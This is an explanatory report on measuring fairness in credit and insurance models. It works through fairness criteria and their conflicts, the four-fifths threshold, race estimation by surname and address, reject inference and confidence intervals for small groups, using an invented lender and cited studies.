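*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. It measures disparity by the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the reference group's rate. Without sensitive inputs, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and an AIR of 0.67, while a neural network had a higher AUC of 0.792 but a lower AIR of 0.58. Membership of the disadvantaged group was estimated from postcode clusters and surname origins, so some applicants were probably misclassified. Accuracy and disparity rose together at this lender, but the comparison does not show how much of the added disparity arose because the neural network could fit more complex relationships between inputs and default (flexibility) and how much arose because it could infer group membership from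 other inputs (triangulation).

If the disparity between groups widens when a flexible model replaces a simple one, and the inputs predict group membership well, the new model may be inferring group membership. An auditor who has group data can check this by repeating Fuster and colleagues' test, which adds group membership to the simple model for testing only. If that reproduces most of the flexible model's gain in accuracy, the lender should look for a different model or drop the inputs that reveal the group. If it does not, a simpler model may still reduce the disparity, but it would fit real risk less well.

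### Factors missing from the data

Besides using proxies, a model can misjudge a group because its data omit a factor that affects risk. Suppose two equally large groups have the same recorded incomes and debts, but members of group B more often work on short contracts, which the lender does not record. At the same score, 4% of group A and 8% of group B default. A model without data on group membership predicts a 6% risk for all applicants with that score. If the lender's cut-off is 5%, it refuses them all, although group A's actual risk is low enough to qualify.

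The sign of a missing factor is a difference in default rates between groups with the same score. Blattner and Nelson found this difference in the US data, where default also varied less with the score among minority and low-income applicants than among others. But their simulations show that noise alone can produce this pattern when groups differ in underlying risk. An auditor who sees it should check whether it persists among people with long, detailed credit files before blaming a missing factor.

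AUC is a poor guide here because it measures only how well a model ranks people. A model can rank the members of each group correctly and still set every estimate for one group too high. In Fuster and colleagues' data, adding race to the random forest raised the AUC only from 0.8634 to 0.8641, but that small gain does not show that the estimates made without race were right for each group.

The best remedy is to record the missing factor, which in this example is the type of employment contract. Adding more cases with the same inputs would not help. Adding group membership as an input would correct the group averages, but in most lending it would also be disparate treatment.

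### Turning scores into refusals

A cut-off can turn a modest gap in scores into a large relative gap in approval rates. Suppose scores in two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 points, and the averages are 700 for group A and 690 for group B. With a cut-off at 620, the lender approves about 95% of A and 92% of B, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR), B's approval rate divided by A's, is 0.97. With the same model and applicants, raising the cut-off to 700 lowers the approval rates to 50% and 42% and the AIR to 0.84. Raising it to 780 lowers the rates to 5.5% and 3.6% and the AIR to about 0.66.

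Chhun and colleagues list such decision rules as a source of discrimination separate from the data and from what the model aims to predict. An auditor can detect the problem by recalculating approval rates at a range of cut-offs. If the disparity changes sharply near the current cut-off, the lender should have a reason for choosing that value. More data, a new target or a different model may change the scores, but the direct remedy is to move the cut-off or replace it with a more gradual rule, such as offering smaller loans to applicants just below it. Charging those applicants more also avoids refusals, but the disparity may then reappear in interest rates, as in Fuster and colleagues' simulation.

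### Feedback from refusals

Refusals also limit the data available to later models. A person who cannot get a loan adds no repayments to her credit file, so the file stays thin and her next score is no more reliable than the last. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis. A lender that stops approving a certain kind of applicant also collects no new cases that could correct its assessment of such applicants.

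Real credit files show that scores are less accurate for people with few accounts, and the lending simulation links that inaccuracy to refusals. Blattner and Nelson also argue that refusals keep files thin, which would complete the loop. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Measuring it would require following similar people for years after some had received loans and others had not.

An auditor with several years of data could compare the files of people who were refused credit with those of similar people accepted at the time. If the accepted group's files grew while the refused group's stayed thin, that would fit the feedback explanation, although the two groups may also differ in ways that led to the original decisions. Retraining the model on the same records would not break the feedback loop. Blattner and Nelson conclude that disadvantaged groups may need more opportunities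 to generate credit data. A lender could provide some by approving a limited number of small loans to applicants just below its cut-off, which would give those borrowers a record and show whether the model had judged their risk correctly.

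## Choosing a fairness measure and why the measures conflict

A lender's results for two groups can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. An auditor may compare what share of each group gets a loan, what share of those who would repay get one, or what share of borrowers repay. When the groups repay at different rates, the two groups usually cannot match on all three measures. The choice of measure depends on which kind of unequal treatment matters most.

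A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Its model puts each applicant in a high or low score band. In both groups, 90% of applicants in the high band would repay a loan, and 50% of those in the low band would. The high band contains 750 applicants from A and 500 from B. The lender approves everyone in the high band and refuses everyone else.

| Group and decision | Would repay | Would default |
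|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 675 | 75 |
| A, refused | 125 | 125 |
| B, approved | 450 | 50 |
| B, refused | 250 | 250 |

Altogether, 800 members of A (80%) and 700 of B (70%) would repay. These percentages are the groups' base rates of repayment. In the formulas that follow, D = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, G is the group and the vertical bar means "among". For example, P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share approved among members of A.

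### Independence

Independence means equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails. Auditors report the gap as a difference (25 percentage points here) or as the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is 50/75, about 0.67.

Chhun and colleagues trace this criterion to the view that present differences between groups result from history and that lenders should not perpetuate them. The best argument for it is that it does not depend on repayment records, which already reflect the harm if past exclusion left one group with little credit history and expensive debts. Auditors also need only decisions and group labels to check it, and the lender has decisions for every applicant, including those it refused.

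A lender could satisfy independence without considering who can repay, for example by approving a random half of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a more likely problem, in which a lender has little past data on one group and so chooses borrowers badly in that group and well in the other, while approving equal shares of both. The paper adds that even perfect predictions would violate independence. A lender that knew who would repay would approve 80% of A and 70% of B.

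### Separation and equal opportunity

Two error rates matter here. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good payers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of eventual defaulters whom it approves. Separation means that both rates are the same in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equal opportunity requires this only for people who would repay (y = 1). Hardt and colleagues introduced both equal opportunity and the fuller criterion, which they called equalized odds.

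The invented lender approves 84.4% of A's good payers (675 of 800) and 64.3% of B's (450 of 700). It approves 37.5% of A's defaulters and 16.7% of B's. It therefore fails both criteria, and a creditworthy member of B has good reason to complain.

These measures rest on the idea that people who would behave alike should have the same chance, whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues defend it partly by its effect on incentives. If a lender predicts badly for a small group, equal opportunity makes the lender take the losses from extra defaults, and the lender can respond by collecting better information. Without the constraint, the group's good payers are harmed instead, through refusals, and they can do little about the model.

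One objection is that the lender never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it has to estimate both rates. Repayment may also be a poor standard if, say, expensive loans caused some of the defaults. Meeting the criterion usually requires a different cut-off for each group, so two applicants with the same risk can get different decisions. Equal opportunity also leaves out applicants who would default, and a loan will harm some of them.

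Readers of published fairness figures should check which outcome counts as positive. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on five public credit datasets, and in one of them the positive class is bad credit. For that dataset, "equal opportunity" compares how well a model identifies bad payers in each group, not how often it wrongly turns down good payers.

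### Sufficiency

Sufficiency means that the same decision implies the same outcome rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B), for d = 1 and d = 0

For approvals, this share is the positive predictive value (PPV). The lender fully meets the criterion because, in both groups, 90% of its borrowers repay and 50% of the people it refuses would have repaid.

An auditor can apply the same idea to scores by checking calibration, which means that predicted risk matches observed risk, within each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score does not guarantee sufficient decisions. If the invented lender approved both bands, the repayment rate within each band would still be the same for A and B, but 80% of A's borrowers would repay and only 70% of B's. An audit report should therefore state whether it tested the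 score or the decision. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for deriving sufficient decisions from calibrated scores, and proves that if the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in PPV is at most twice the largest calibration error.

Sufficiency suits someone who thinks recorded differences in risk are real and that a lender may act on them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give a strong argument for it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 90% meant a 90% probability for one group and an 80% probability for another, anyone using it would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group.

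But sufficiency doesn't limit how many good payers a lender turns away. The invented lender refuses 250 of B's 700 good payers and 125 of A's 800. If it ignored everything about B's members except their group average and gave each of them a 70% chance of repaying, the score would still be calibrated, because 70% of them do repay. With a cut-off at 75%, the lender would then refuse everyone in B, including all 700 good payers.

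### What changing the rule does

Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender $100 and each default costs it $200. The current rule produces 1,125 repaid loans and 125 defaults, for a profit of $87,500. A loan to someone in the low band loses $50 on average, so the lender has a commercial reason to refuse that band.

To equalise approval rates, the lender could approve 250 of B's 500 low-band applicants at random. Half of them would default, and profit would fall by $12,500. The AIR would rise to 1, but sufficiency would fail, because 76.7% of B's borrowers would repay, against 90% of A's. Separation would still fail, because the lender would approve similar shares of good payers, 82.1% in B and 84.4% in A, but 58.3% of B's defaulters and 37.5% of A's. A low-band applicant in B would have a 50% chance of a loan, while an equally risky applicant in A would have none. In the United States, such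 a rule would generally be disparate treatment.

Suppose the lender aims for equal opportunity instead. It must approve about 591 of B's good payers, 141 more than before. Only half of the low band would repay, so the lender has to approve about 281 low-band applicants, at a cost of about $14,060. The approval rate in B rises to 78.1%, above A's 75%, and the share of B's borrowers who repay falls to 75.6%. Loans now go to about 191 of the 300 applicants in B who would default.

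Neither criterion specifies which group's rate should change. The lender could also achieve equal opportunity by refusing about 179 of A's high-band applicants and approving nobody new in B. That would cost $12,500, less than approving more applicants in B, but it would deny loans to about 161 people in A who would have repaid. An auditor who reports only that the gap has closed would not reveal these refusals.

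Full separation requires changing decisions in both groups. The most profitable way to achieve it is to refuse about 123 of group A's high-band applicants and approve about 88 of group B's low-band applicants.

| Rule | Approved, A / B | AIR | Good payers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B | Borrowers who repay, A / B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 75% / 50% | 0.67 | 84.4% / 64.3% | 37.5% / 16.7% | 90% / 90% | $87,500 |
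| Equal approval rates | 75% / 75% | 1.00 | 84.4% / 82.1% | 37.5% / 58.3% | 90% / 76.7% | $75,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 75% / 78.1% | 1.04 | 84.4% / 84.4% | 37.5% / 63.5% | 90% / 75.6% | about $73,440 |
| Full separation | 62.7% / 58.8% | 0.94 | 70.6% / 70.6% | 31.4% / 31.4% | 90% / 84.0% | about $74,510 |

Hardt and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected characteristic. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, and compared each rule's profit with that of the most profitable rule, which set a separate cut-off for each racial group. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds kept 80.2% and equal approval rates kept 69.8%. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than White people to qualify under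 the single cut-off.

Those figures are old, and they describe defaults on any account rather than on a new loan. Their order also doesn't hold in general. In the invented example, raising B's overall approval rate to A's costs less than raising the approval rate of B's good payers to that of A's good payers. The cost depends on how scores are distributed within each group and on how much a default costs, so a lender has to calculate it from its own portfolio.

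### Why the measures conflict

Counting people is enough to derive the conflict between sufficiency and separation. Take a group of N applicants and let p be its base rate of repayment. Then pN people would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pN of them. A share PPV of all approved borrowers repay, so for each approved good payer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. The group contains (1 − p)N defaulters altogether. Dividing the approved defaulters by all defaulters gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

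FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, this is 4 × 1/9 × 0.844, or 37.5%. For group B, it is 2.33 × 1/9 × 0.643, or 16.7%. If a better model gave both groups the same PPV and TPR, only p/(1 − p) would differ, at 4 for A and 2.33 for B, so the lender would approve A's defaulters 1.7 times as often as B's. No model or cut-off can change this while the base rates differ.

Chouldechova published this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended,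 so a label with equal predictive value had to produce unequal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores. Their conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for good payers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate. That average is also a mix of the good payers' average, m1, and the defaulters' average, m0, in the proportions p and 1 − p. If m1 and m0 are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

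pA − pB = (pA − pB) × (m1 − m0)

With different base rates, m1 − m0 must equal 1, so every good payer has a score of 100% and every defaulter a score of zero. The invented lender's scores are far from that, as good payers average 83.8% in A and 75.7% in B.

Independence conflicts with separation for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, their approval rates differ by (pA − pB) × (TPR − FPR), which is zero only when the lender approves defaulters and good payers at the same rate. Under the full-separation rule in the table, the 10-point difference in base rates times the 39.2-point difference between the TPR and the FPR gives the remaining 3.9-point gap in approval rates.

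The experiments by Giang and colleagues include examples of that useless solution. On four of their five datasets, at least one model had no gap between men and women in approval rates or in either error rate. Each of these models also had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the score a model gets by giving everyone the same answer. In one case the researchers still count the model as superior because it scored best on most of their measures, although gaps of zero mean little without a check on predictive value.

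Independence and full sufficiency cannot both hold either when base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by the approval rate. If the approval rate and both repayment rates were equal across the groups, the base rates would have to be equal too. But a lender can equalise the approval rate and the repayment rate among approved applicants, which leaves the difference among those it refuses. If the invented lender turned away 250 of A's high-band applicants, it would approve 50% of each group, and 90% of borrowers in each group would repay. Among refused applicants, 70% of A's would have repaid and 50% of B's, but the lender's records would not show this because refused applicants have no loans to repay.

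Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive all three conflicts from one equation. They also calculate the minimum unfairness a useful decision must involve. The gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR is always at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the distance between TPR and FPR. For the invented lender's original rule, this minimum is under 5 points, while the actual total is about 46. The theorem therefore accounts for only a small part of the disparity, and a lender that cites the impossibility results in response to an audit should show how close its total is to the minimum.

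### Exceptions and approximate fairness

Equal base rates remove the conflict, but they do not make a model fair, because it can still predict far worse for one group than for the other. Perfect prediction reconciles separation with sufficiency but, as the perfect-foresight case showed, leaves approval rates unequal when base rates differ. There is also a narrow exception for decisions, when a lender is so cautious that nobody it approves defaults. PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, and the TPRs can match as well.

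In practice, lenders accept small gaps between groups, which loosens the theorems' requirements. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all their fairness conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) similarly shows that the conflict weakens gradually as larger gaps are allowed. Neither result gives a particular lender much help in judging how close to perfect prediction or equal base rates it needs to be.

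In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether some selection of people could keep FPR, PPV and the share of missed positives nearly equal across groups. They used five datasets, including one on Taiwanese credit card customers. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found such selections for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes 20. Only 3 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected characteristic had none.

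This result is more encouraging than the theorems suggest, but the researchers searched with the true outcomes already known. They showed that a suitable list of people exists, which is much easier than building a model that finds it in advance. Solutions were also more plentiful when base rates were near 50%. There were many when the groups' base rates differed by 21 points around an average of 54%, but none when they differed by 18 points around an average of 11%. Default rates on ordinary loans are usually low, so lenders are closer to the second case.

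The invented lender can satisfy four fairness measures at once if each allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the groups. It would approve 600 high-band applicants in A, all 500 in B, and 60 low-band applicants in B. The approval rate would be 60% in A and 56% in B overall, 67.5% and 68.6% among applicants who would repay, and 30% and 26.7% among those who would default. Among approved borrowers, 90% in A and 85.7% in B would repay. The lender would lose $13,500 and refuse 150 high-band applicants in A, 135 of whom would have repaid.

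### Which measure suits which decision

No set of these measures can show that a model is fair. Two very different models can look identical from their results. Hardt and colleagues construct two scores to show this. One uses an input such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts default only because it reveals the applicant's group. The other uses wealth, which affects repayment directly. Every measure defined above gives the same result for both scores, so an auditor has to examine what the inputs mean. Matsui Smola and Smola prove more generally that if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes any finite list of such criteria will fail some other criterion.

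The choice of fairness measure should start from the harm an error causes. Chhun and colleagues advise against independence, which requires equal approval rates across groups, when base rates differ substantially, and they find no requirement for it in French or EU financial law. They link sufficiency to prudence because it keeps approvals equally reliable across groups, and separation to inclusion because it protects eligible people from refusal. The choice also depends on whether the lender regards the difference in risk between groups as a legitimate basis for decisions or as the legacy of past inequality.

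For loan approval, equal opportunity most closely matches the complaint of a refused applicant who would have repaid, and it is a sensible main measure if the lender can credibly estimate refused applicants' outcomes. An auditor should report the FPR beside it, since approving more of one group's future defaulters can leave that group with more unpayable debt. Calibration within each group is a necessary check on the score. The AIR is still worth reporting because it needs no repayment data and because US disparate-impact cases usually begin with a gap in approval rates. Tests based on the profit from marginal loans, like the one Dobbie and colleagues ran, assess whether the lender held both groups to the same standard, which is a separate question.

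Calibration is the first measure to check in pricing. If a lender overestimates one group's risk, that group pays too much, and comparing average interest rates alone would not reveal it. EU insurance law follows similar reasoning. The Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* judgment bars insurers from using sex to set premiums, but Chhun and colleagues read it as still allowing average premiums to differ for legitimate reasons such as engine size. Calibration is not enough by itself, however. If the invented lender charged the low band more instead of refusing it, 36% of B's good payers would pay the higher price, compared with 16% of A's. The auditor should therefore compare prices both among people with the same score and among people who repaid.

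Offers differ because a mistaken invitation usually does little damage, while a person who never receives one may lose an opportunity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, and an invitation to speak to an adviser is much the same. In lending terms, this measure is equal opportunity among the people who would qualify or benefit. Firms rarely know which of the customers they never contacted belong to that group, so comparing offer rates among customers who meet the product's stated conditions is often the practical substitute. The auditor must first decide whether the offer is favourable at all, since being invited more often to take an expensive loan is no advantage. These yes-or-no measures do not suit a ranked list, where the concern is exposure, the attention an item can expect from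 its position.

A firm should choose its main fairness measure before seeing the results and report the others too, because the choice can change how successful a correction appears. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found this in an evaluation across several fields. On student data, constraining one model's gap in error rates reduced that gap by 64%, but constraining its gap in approval rates instead reduced that gap by only 9%. For another model on medical data, the error-rate gap fell by 12% and the approval-rate gap by 81% when each was constrained.

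### The four-fifths threshold

The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, treats an AIR below 0.80 as a warning sign. It comes from 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, and American lenders have also adopted it. Chhun and colleagues describe it as a pragmatic indicator with no firm scientific basis, and they find no universal threshold for any other fairness measure either.

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a lender approves 95% of the reference group, another group's approval rate can fall to 76% without taking the AIR below 0.80, even though that group is then refused almost five times as often. In marketing, an offer that reaches 2% of one group and 1.5% of another has an AIR of 0.75 and fails the 0.80 threshold, although the difference is only five people in a thousand. The size of the disparity also depends on whether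 approvals or refusals are compared. Approval rates of 95% and 90% give an AIR of 0.95, well above the threshold, but the second group's refusal rate is double the first's.

A ratio close to 1 may not be good evidence of fairness either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a credit model that came close to parity only because it marked roughly two in five borrowers in each quartile as likely defaulters.

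The invented lender could reach an AIR of 0.80 by approving 100 low-band members of B, at a cost of $5,000. It would then approve 71.4% of B's good payers and 84.4% of A's, a gap of 13 percentage points that the AIR threshold would not flag. An AIR below 0.80 is a good reason to investigate, but an AIR of 0.80 or higher should not end an inquiry when the lender refuses one group's good payers far more often than the other's.

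## Measuring disparities when data are missing or samples are small

The invented lender's records gave every applicant's group and showed which refused applicants would have repaid. A real auditor may have no record of race, cannot observe how a refused loan would have turned out, and may find only a few dozen applicants from the group of most interest. Any of these gaps can move the measured adverse impact ratio (AIR) across the 0.80 threshold even if the lender's treatment of applicants has not changed.

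### Estimating race from names and addresses

Chhun and colleagues found in the French supervisor's workshops that most banks and insurers hold data on sex, age and place of residence but little else useful for testing for bias. US lenders rarely record race outside home lending because the law restricts asking for it. Auditors usually estimate it instead with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address.

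The method starts with the surname. Suppose census tables show that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, leaving other groups aside. It then considers where she lives. Suppose her neighbourhood is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, multiplies the two figures for each group. This gives 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White. Dividing 1.8 by the total of 2.5 puts the probability that she is Black at 72%. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the general formula for surname s, area g and group r as

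P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all groups. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by the frequency of the person's first name in each group.

BISG assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname carries no information about where they live. Xin and colleagues say this is often implausible because relatives with the same surname may live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of Florida voters in which BISG misclassified 15.1% of people and often labelled members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. When a surname is missing from the census tables, standard BISG falls back on a generic guess. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that replacing this guess with a prediction from the full name greatly weakened the link between errors and neighbourhood income.

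### When proxies shrink or inflate the gap

An auditor can use BISG probabilities to assign each person to one group, or use them as weights. The applicant above would count as Black under a 50% threshold but would be dropped from the analysis under an 80% threshold. With weights, she counts as 0.72 of a Black applicant and 0.28 of a White one. The auditor then estimates the approval rate for Black applicants by adding up the approved applicants' probabilities of being Black and dividing by the same sum for all applicants.

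Random errors in group labels shrink the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B, the groups are equally large, and a fifth of each is labelled as the other. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 70% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%), while the rate for those labelled B is 55%. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) rises from 0.67 to 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

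The distortion can be worse for a small group, even with more accurate labels. If B makes up only 10% of applicants and a tenth of each group has the wrong label, half of the people labelled B actually belong to A. B's approval rate then appears to be 62.5%, and the AIR 0.84. Xin and colleagues prove a similar result for regressions, which many audits use to compare groups after adjusting for factors such as credit score. When estimated race replaces true race, each group's coefficient becomes a mixture of the true effects for several groups, which tends to pull estimates towards the majority's.

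But labelling errors are often not random, and non-random errors can exaggerate the gap. BISG became notorious when it was used to support a $98 million fine against a major US car lender, and critics complained that it overstated disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) set out to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. In one of their examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so its true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B finds rates of 100% and 0%, because approved members of B are counted as A and refused members of A are counted as B.

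Probability weights give the correct answer in that example, but not in general. Chen and colleagues show that weights are reliable only if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Weighting understates the gap if, among such people, members of A are approved more often than members of B, and overstates it if they are approved less often.

| What drives approval | True gap (points) | Gap with one label each | Gap with weights |
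|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership; a fifth of labels wrong at random | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| Neighbourhood income only | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood income, with B favoured over neighbours from A | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' reported race. They used location alone as the proxy because the public data omit names. Single labels overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them. The overstatement grew as the threshold for assigning a label rose. At a threshold of 90%, 63% of applicants received no label. The researchers warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, because its smaller error came from two opposing errors that partly cancelled.

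Chernenko and Scharfstein (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program*, also warn that errors in measuring race can overstate or understate a disparity. They studied emergency loans to Florida restaurants during the COVID-19 pandemic and took owners' self-reported race from voter registration records. Black-owned restaurants were 25% less likely than White-owned ones to receive a loan, and location accounted for about 5 percentage points of that difference. When location affects who gets a loan, as it did here, an address-based proxy for race can overstate the gap.

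Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, tested seven estimation methods against self-reported race on 267,212 loans from the same programme. The outcome they studied was whether the loan came from a fintech lender. Depending on the method and the pair of groups, the estimated gap could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. The methods that classified individuals best did not necessarily estimate gaps best, so high classification accuracy is weak evidence that a disparity estimate is correct. A newer method, BIRDiE, came close to the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location, and it did worse for Asian borrowers, whose surnames also reflect different countries of origin.

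An auditor should therefore report both the weighted estimate and the labelled one, with the threshold used. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited a US lending platform using weights for the main results and each person's most likely group as a check, and the results were similar. Agreement is reassuring but does not prove that either estimate is right. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy data alone generally cannot identify a disparity. In the last row of the table, an auditor who knew only each neighbourhood's make-up and overall approval rate could conclude only that the gap was somewhere between 94 points in A's favour and 14 points in B's.

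### Collecting group data instead

Where the law allows it, asking people directly avoids most of these errors, but many will not answer. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that whether people report their race is correlated with economic outcomes. Applicants may be especially unwilling to fill in a survey from a lender that refused them. The lender knows its decision for everyone, so it can at least compare approval rates between people who answered and people who did not. If those who answer resemble the rest, even a modest number of answers helps the lender check how often BISG is wrong among its applicants.

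Another option is to link the lender's records to a source that records race, as Chernenko and Scharfstein did with voter registrations. A trusted third party, such as a statistics office or an independent auditor, could do the matching and return only approval rates by group, so the lender never learns any individual's race. This method relies on accurate matching and on the third party's security, and it leaves out anyone missing from the outside source, such as people not registered to vote.

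Privacy-preserving methods reduce the need for that trust. With secure computation, the lender and the holder of the group data can calculate approval rates from encrypted records without seeing each other's files. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that lenders lacked secure protocols for this kind of test. The holder can also add random noise to published totals to prevent anyone from working out an individual's data. Noise that changes the count by five approvals shifts the rate by only 0.05 percentage points in a group of 10,000, but by about 8 points in a group of 60. Neither technique helps if nobody has collected the group data.

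If a lender can lawfully collect data, self-reports from a well-designed sample are the best starting point, and linked records are a good check on them. BISG is better suited to screening a portfolio for large gaps than to deciding a close case.

### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Selective labels affect any measure that depends on repayment, even when group data are perfect, because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. Coots and colleagues had payment histories for 79,251 loans that a platform had funded. They could test how the platform priced those loans, but they could not tell from the histories how many good payers it had refused. Comparing default rates among approved borrowers requires no data on refusals, but these rates can differ between groups even when a lender applies one standard to everyone.

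The invented lender approved 750 members of A, of whom 675 repaid, and 500 members of B, of whom 450 repaid. To calculate the true positive rate (TPR), the share of good payers it approved, an auditor also needs the number of good payers among the 250 refused members of A and the 500 refused members of B, and those numbers are missing.

Methods that estimate these missing outcomes are called reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender trains a model on its borrowers and uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. This assumes that accepted and refused people with the same recorded data would repay equally often. The assumption fails if a loan officer turned people down for a good reason that was not recorded. It is also hard to defend under a strict cut-off, because the lender has no borrowers below it and the model has to extrapolate.

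Reject inference can also hide the bias an audit is meant to detect. Suppose the invented lender's model predicts that 30% of B's refused applicants would have repaid, when the true figure is 50%, but predicts A's rate correctly. B's estimated TPR rises from 64% to 75%, and the gap with A shrinks from 20 points to 9. An auditor should not fill in missing outcomes with the same model that was used to refuse applicants.

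Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere or have other debts, so credit files can show whether they repaid those debts. Blattner and Nelson used this approach for failed mortgage applications. It assumes that repayment of the other debt is a good guide to whether the applicant would have repaid the refused loan, which is doubtful when the other debt is a small card balance and the refused loan is a 30-year mortgage. Comparing lenient and strict examiners, as Dobbie and colleagues did, provides outcomes for some people whom a stricter examiner would have refused. This method requires applications to be assigned to examiners almost at random, and it provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient examiner refuses.

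An auditor can calculate bounds instead of guessing one value. If any share of the refused applicants, from none to all, might have repaid, A's TPR lies between 73% and 100% and B's between 47% and 100%. The data alone therefore cannot show which group's good payers fared worse. If the auditor can justify assuming that between 30% and 70% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the ranges narrow to 79–90% for A and 56–75% for B. The gap is then between 4 and 34 points, always to B's disadvantage. Comparing the two sets of bounds shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

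Randomised approvals require the weakest assumption. The lender approves a random fifth of the applicants it would normally refuse in each group and records whether they repay. For the invented lender, this means 50 extra loans in A and 100 in B. Half of these borrowers repay, so the auditor can estimate a TPR of roughly 81–88% for A and 60–69% for B, allowing for sampling error. At an average loss of $50 per loan, the experiment costs $7,500. It also leaves about 75 people with loans they cannot repay, which is a reason to keep the loans small and to exclude applicants who are very likely to default.

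| Method | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Predicting from accepted borrowers | Accepted and refused people with the same data repay equally often |
| Using repayment of other debts | Other debts are a good guide to the refused loan |
| Comparing lenient and strict examiners | Assignment to examiners is close to random |
| Bounds | None for the widest range; limits on repayment among the refused for a narrower one |
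| Randomised approvals | Chance alone picks the extra borrowers, and later applicants resemble them |

### Confidence intervals for small groups

Suppose a lender approves 30 of 60 applicants from group B and 750 of 1,000 from group A. The AIR is again 0.67, but a few decisions going the other way among the 60 would change it noticeably. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with such a result. Chhun and colleagues recommend reporting one with every fairness measure. For a ratio, a common method works on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

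SE = √[(1 − pB)/(nB × pB) + (1 − pA)/(nA × pA)]

Here p is a group's approval rate and n its number of applicants. The formula gives √(0.5/30 + 0.25/750), or about 0.13. Multiplying and dividing 0.67 by e^(1.96 × 0.13) gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.86. The lender almost certainly approves B less often than A, since the interval excludes 1, but the AIR could be above or below 0.80. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding thousands of applicants from A would hardly narrow the interval.

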